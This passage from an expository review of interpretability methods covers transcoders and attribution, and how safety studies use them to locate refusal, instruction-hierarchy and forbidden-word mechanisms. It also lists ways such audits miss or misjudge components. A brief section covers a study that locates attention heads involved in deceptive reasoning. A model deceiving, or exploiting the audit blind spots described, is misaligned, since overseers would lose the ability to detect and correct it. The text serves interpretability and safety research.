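The training objective favours such shortcuts because activating another feature adds a large penalty, while letting an active feature write to more layers adds little. Lange and colleagues found signs of this tendency in real models. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the attribution to the top token came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers with per-layer transcoders. Zhuo and colleagues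 also found that early layers of Qwen3-8B-Base received more features than their low reconstruction error would suggest.

This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits of these models and the method was designed partly to shorten paths. The residual stream grows from layer to layer, so later layers may have to repeatedly amplify what early layers wrote. Combining those repetitions into one feature simplifies the graph without losing a step in the reasoning. In one analogy about capitals, combining them reduced the average path length from 3.7 edges to 2.3. However, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it can also hide real interactions, such as "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other across layers.

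In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) computed how the output of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B responds to small changes in its input, and did the same for a per-layer transcoder. The two matrices of derivatives had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Features that closely matched a single MLP neuron accounted for almost all of this agreement, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. Most features also depended on the random starting point. Only about 22,000 of the million features in their widest transcoder had a close match when they retrained it from a different start.

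A cosine of 0.3 covers all input directions, including many that ordinary text may never vary, so it cannot be converted into an error for any particular edge. It shows, however, that a transcoder can reconstruct an MLP's outputs fairly well and still respond quite differently from the MLP when the input changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and trained a linear correction for their combined output. This method predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Neurons are therefore worth including as a baseline in graph studies, although transcoders were much better at isolating narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases.

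*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, which is to penalize differences between the derivatives of the transcoder and the MLP during training. This could make the transcoder respond more accurately to small changes, but graphs would still need a way to represent changes in attention and scale.

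## Safety studies that rely on these attributions

Researchers now use attributions to find the parts of a model that make it refuse a request, ignore an instruction or use a forbidden word. Anthropic also experimented with attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's system card, which is its safety report. The other interpretability methods it tried include sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

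Five studies from 2026 show how such work handles normalization and MLPs. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee et al.) examines models that follow a user's instruction when it conflicts with a higher-priority one. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana) examines a model that uses a word after the prompt has forbidden it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He et al.) and *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth et al.) study the refusal of harmful requests. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* studies the signal that separates true statements from false ones.

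| Study | Models | What gets a score | Normalization | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, 7B to 70B | Heads, split by source text | Ignored | No score; later responses ignored |
| Rana | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Attention and MLP output of each layer | Final scale frozen | One score per layer |
| Weng and colleagues | 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, 1B to 27B | Attention and MLP output of each layer | Final scale recomputed before and after each output | One score per layer |
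| *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* | 14 models of about 3B or less | Attention and MLP output of each layer | No final scale; output normalization included for Gemma 2 | Also split into gate and value |
| Eswar and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen3, 1B to 8B | Rows of weight matrices | Scale frozen in one method, free to vary in the other | Scored row by row |

### Conflicting instructions

Zeng and colleagues computed each head's DLA score for the first token of the answer and split it by the text the head read from. They marked a head as faulty if the lower-priority instruction contributed more to the chosen token than the higher-priority one. In the faulty heads, they multiplied the stored value vectors by 3.5 for the higher-priority text and by 0.25 for the conflicting text. The model then generated its answer from the edited values.

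On one set of prompts, steering the heads selected by score raised the share of answers in which Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the higher-priority instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%. Steering a random half of the heads gave 58.6%, and steering only the heads ruled out by score gave 5.4%. But steering every head gave 83.9%, so selecting heads by score did not improve obedience over steering all of them. It mainly reduced side effects, with 0.02% of answers collapsing into repetition, compared with 0.29% when all heads were steered.

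This is good evidence that the chosen heads can control which instruction the model follows, but weaker evidence that they caused the original failure, because tripling a value vector pushes a head's output well outside its usual range. A more direct test would replace the heads' outputs with their outputs from a prompt without the conflict.

Leaving out the final scale did little harm to the selection, since the scale divides both of a head's contributions by the same number. Leaving out the gain is riskier, because doing so can change which contribution is larger. Suppose the readout row is $(1,1)$, the higher-priority text contributes $(2,0)$ and the conflicting text contributes $(0,3)$. The head looks faulty, because 3 exceeds 2. If the gain is $(1,0.5)$, the true contributions are 2 and 1.5, so the head is not faulty.

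DLA also omits the heads' effects through later layers. When Zeng and colleagues chose heads with a gradient score, which includes an estimate of those effects, obedience was 83.8%. The omission therefore made no visible difference, but steering every head worked equally well, so the test could not reveal many wrongly chosen heads.

When the two instructions agreed, the steering lowered Llama's score for resisting hijacking attempts from 66.2 to 57.6.

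### Forbidden words

Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The model used the word anyway in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the prohibition was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was at least 0.8.

DLA attributes the rule-breaking to the last layers. On the high-probability prompts, the MLP in the final layer added 12.4 logits to the forbidden word when the model broke the rule and 9.7 when it obeyed. Attention in the same layer subtracted 0.8 and 1.2, respectively.

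Each score uses the scale of its own prompt, so differences between the two groups can come from the scale. A scale 22% smaller in the failures would turn 9.7 into 12.4 with no change in what the MLP wrote. But it would also have strengthened attention's opposition, which was weaker in the failures, so the scale cannot explain everything. The scores are also raw logits for a single word, so part of the gap of 2.7 could be an amount that the MLP adds to every word, which would not affect the answer.

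Rana tested the scores by patching in activations from runs without the prohibition. Replacing the attention output of any single layer changed the word's probability by at most 0.10. The other patches replaced the whole residual stream, and none replaced an MLP output alone, so Rana did not directly test the largest difference in the scores.

Patching the residual stream after the final layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed. Only the readout follows that layer, so the patch must reproduce the output of the run without the prohibition. The 0.38 increase therefore measures the prohibition's whole effect, and patches at earlier layers are more informative about where that effect arises. Those patches changed the probability very little up to layer 17, counting from 0, and raised it by 0.24 at layer 26.

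The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes, so this pattern does not show that mentioning the word primed the model to fail.

### Refusal

Weng and colleagues measured how strongly the residual stream favours words that open a refusal over words that open a compliant answer. They measured this before and after each attention and MLP output was added, recomputing the final scale each time, and scored the output by the difference. The scores add up exactly to the total change from the embedding to the final stream, but they depend on the order of the layers, as READ's do.

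The study measured each layer's contribution to refusal as its average score on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. By this measure, MLPs contributed more than attention in all 18 instruction-tuned models. The last quarter of the layers accounted for 23% of the MLPs' positive contributions in the base models and 64% after post-training.

The scores also depend on where in the output an auditor measures them. In six reasoning models, the MLPs' combined contribution stayed weak throughout the written reasoning and jumped to a median of 16.8 at the start of the answer.

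Attention still contributes to refusal. In all 36 models, simple classifiers could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones more easily using attention outputs than MLP outputs. When Weng and colleagues altered early attention outputs, the refusal reading shifted. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values undid much of the shift, while restoring later attention outputs undid substantially less. Some of attention's influence on refusal evidently passes through MLPs, and the attribution assigns that influence to the MLPs because they write last.

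Each row of a weight matrix produces one entry of a layer's output. Eswar and colleagues used relevance propagation and integrated gradients to estimate how each row affected the margin between refusing and complying. They then zeroed the rows that favoured compliance on harmful prompts but not on matched harmless ones.

In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 1% to 2% of the rows raised the refusal rate on prompts about hate and crime from 49% or less to between 82% and 95%. The model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. A control supports using relevance propagation to choose the rows. On hate prompts, zeroing the chosen rows gave 81% refusal, while zeroing equal numbers of random rows from the same layers gave 27% on average. However, the edit was imprecise, since it also raised refusals on a harder set of harmless requests that look dangerous, from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

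### A truth signal and an exact sum

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compares pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". It uses the main direction in which their residual streams differ as a truth axis. It then projects each attention and MLP output onto this axis, so the calculation does not involve the final normalization.

Before interpreting any results, the author checked that the attention and MLP outputs at each layer added up to the change in the residual stream. The median relative error was about $10^{-7}$. This check is good at finding mistakes in how the code records outputs. In Gemma 2, the error was 0.94 when the code recorded them before the model's output normalization and $8\times10^{-8}$ when it recorded them afterwards.

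It could not detect a mistake in the study's first interpretation. At the layer where truth was easiest to read, the MLP seemed to strengthen the signal, and the next layer's MLP seemed to weaken it. But the author had fitted the axis to a stream that already contained the first MLP's output. Fitting it just before that MLP reversed the sign of the MLP's contribution, from +0.57 to −0.41 standard deviations in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from +0.54 to −1.17 in Llama-3.2-1B. The outputs and their sum were the same in both analyses.

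Interventions supported part of the revised account, in which MLPs work against the existing truth signal. Zeroing the MLP outputs in the three layers after the peak made truth easier to read in all nine models tested. The AUC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, rose by between 0.05 and 0.21.

Removing only the part of the MLP output that lay along the axis raised the AUC by just 0.014 on average, although it helped in 17 of 18 tests and removing a random direction had no effect. The author concludes that this part is too small to explain most of the loss. Removing the rest of the output, whose score is zero by definition, lowered the AUC at later layers by 0.02 to 0.03 in three of six models, so those layers must use some of it. All these tests measured how readable truth was inside the model, not whether its answers were true.

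### Four ways an audit could go wrong

An audit could miss a component that acts through the scale, as confidence neurons do. Rana's frozen-scale scores would be near zero for such a component. Suppose a refusal leads a harmful answer by 3 logits and no other continuation matters, so the harmful answer has a probability of 4.7%. A component that raises the final scale by 20% cuts the lead to 2.5 and raises the probability to 7.6%, but it cannot change which answer ranks first. Rana's comparison of failures and successes is therefore largely unaffected, because it sorted prompts by the top-ranked answer, but the violation rates over random samples could change. This harm is inferred, as none of the five studies reports a safety failure that such a component caused.

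An audit could also blame a component whose output later layers erase. In Weng and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, attention layers that lowered the refusal reading on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones outweighed those that raised it by 1.20 to 1. A layer that appears to weaken refusal may therefore have little effect on the final answer. Opposite scores don't prove erasure, since two layers can respond to different information. Altering the earlier layer and checking whether the opposing output disappears would show whether erasure occurs. Janiak and colleagues showed misleading scores of this kind for a head in a small language model, but the effect of such scores on a safety audit is still an inference.

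Backups create the opposite danger, that an audit clears a component because removing it changes nothing. Among the smaller Pythia models, deleting the main name-retrieval heads even improved the answer slightly. There is a related redundancy in refusal. The two methods of Eswar and colleagues shared only 6% to 11% of the rows in their top 1%, yet zeroing rows from either list produced refusal. An auditor with one list would have cleared about nine in ten of the rows on the other. The experiments demonstrated this redundancy, but they zeroed whole sets of rows and do not establish the importance of any single row. It is again an inference that an auditor would leave a dangerous mechanism in place as a result.

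Finally, a component near the cutoff can be wrongly included or excluded. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for heads involved in deception by comparing honest and deceptive continuations of a model's reasoning. It ranks heads by attribution patching and intervenes on a small set of them. If the gradient underestimates a head's effect, the head can be left out of that set, as the repeated-name head L4H11 could be in GPT-2 Small. That example comes from a name-copying task, so the harm to a study of deception is also an inference.

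The clearest demonstrated harm comes from a different mistake, selecting rows by the size of their activations. When Eswar and colleagues did this, an edit meant to increase refusal of hateful requests lowered the refusal rate from 49% to 12%. Activation size had looked dependable in their tests on general text, where rankings from 8 and from 128 samples had a correlation of 0.994, but a very stable ranking can still pick the wrong rows.

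### Consistency and specificity

Even a correct list of important components may reveal little about the behaviour under study. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this on six ordinary tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers scored components using relevance patching and a form of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of components by score. A task's circuit was the set of components that were in the top 10% for at least half of its prompts.

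| Measure | Heads and whole MLPs, path average | Heads and whole MLPs, RelP | Single neurons, path average | Single neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

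Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to their task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but most of the neurons that mattered for one prompt did not recur across the task's prompts.

The choice of method made a large difference. The two methods' scores for the same components had a rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits. This was lower than the overlap of 0.56 between the path-average circuits for two different tasks.

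None of the six tasks concerns safety, but safety studies could easily have the same problem. If ablating a proposed refusal circuit stops refusals, that may be because the circuit contains MLPs that every task needs. Fine-grained edits can still be useful when consistency is low, though. Eswar and colleagues found their rows with only 64 pairs of prompts, and the edits for hate and crime still produced refusal rates of 76% to 98% on a separate benchmark.

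### Checks in order of cost

The evidence justifies seven checks, starting with the cheapest. Costs are for one prompt unless stated otherwise.

1. **Add up the parts.** This takes one run, in 32-bit precision, since rounding can make a correct sum look wrong. The auditor should also compare the final readout with the model's real output. The first version of Rana's paper applied the final normalization twice when reading out the last layer, an error that this comparison exposes.

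2. **Recompute the final scale without each component.** The vectors from the first run are enough, so this costs almost nothing. It reveals components that act through the scale and gives their direct effects. The calculation should include the gain and use a difference between two answers where possible.

3. **Score prompts on which the model behaved well.** This takes one run per extra prompt. It would show at once that a supposed cause of failure, like attention to the forbidden word, is just as common in successes. If the scores depend on a fitted direction, the auditor should refit it without the output of the component being scored.

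4. **Get a second estimate.** Attribution patching costs about as much as four runs, and the curvature-based reliability score adds more backward passes. Components on which the estimates disagree should go on to the next step, even if they fall below the cutoff.

5. **Patch the leading components and those just below the cutoff.** Each takes one run per replacement value, and values from several matching prompts are better than zeros. Equal-sized random sets from the same layers show whether the chosen components matter more than their neighbours. *The Point of No Return* adds a useful control, which is to insert activations from unrelated deceptive answers. If these reduce deception as much as honest activations do, the effect comes from the disturbance.

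6. **Test complete answers, including answers to unrelated and harmless requests.** Generation takes longer than reading one logit, but it measures the behaviour itself. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares its top five heads with random heads by the change along a refusal direction, the same direction that it used to choose them. A change in the model's answers would be more independent evidence.

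7. **Search for backups before clearing a component.** With the suspected components removed, the auditor measures the effect of deleting each remaining one. In Qwen3-4B, this takes about 1,200 runs per prompt, and comparing the results with the same deletions in the intact model takes as many again, so it is practical only for a few prompts and a short list of suspects. It is most worthwhile when a component has a high direct score but removing it seems to do nothing.
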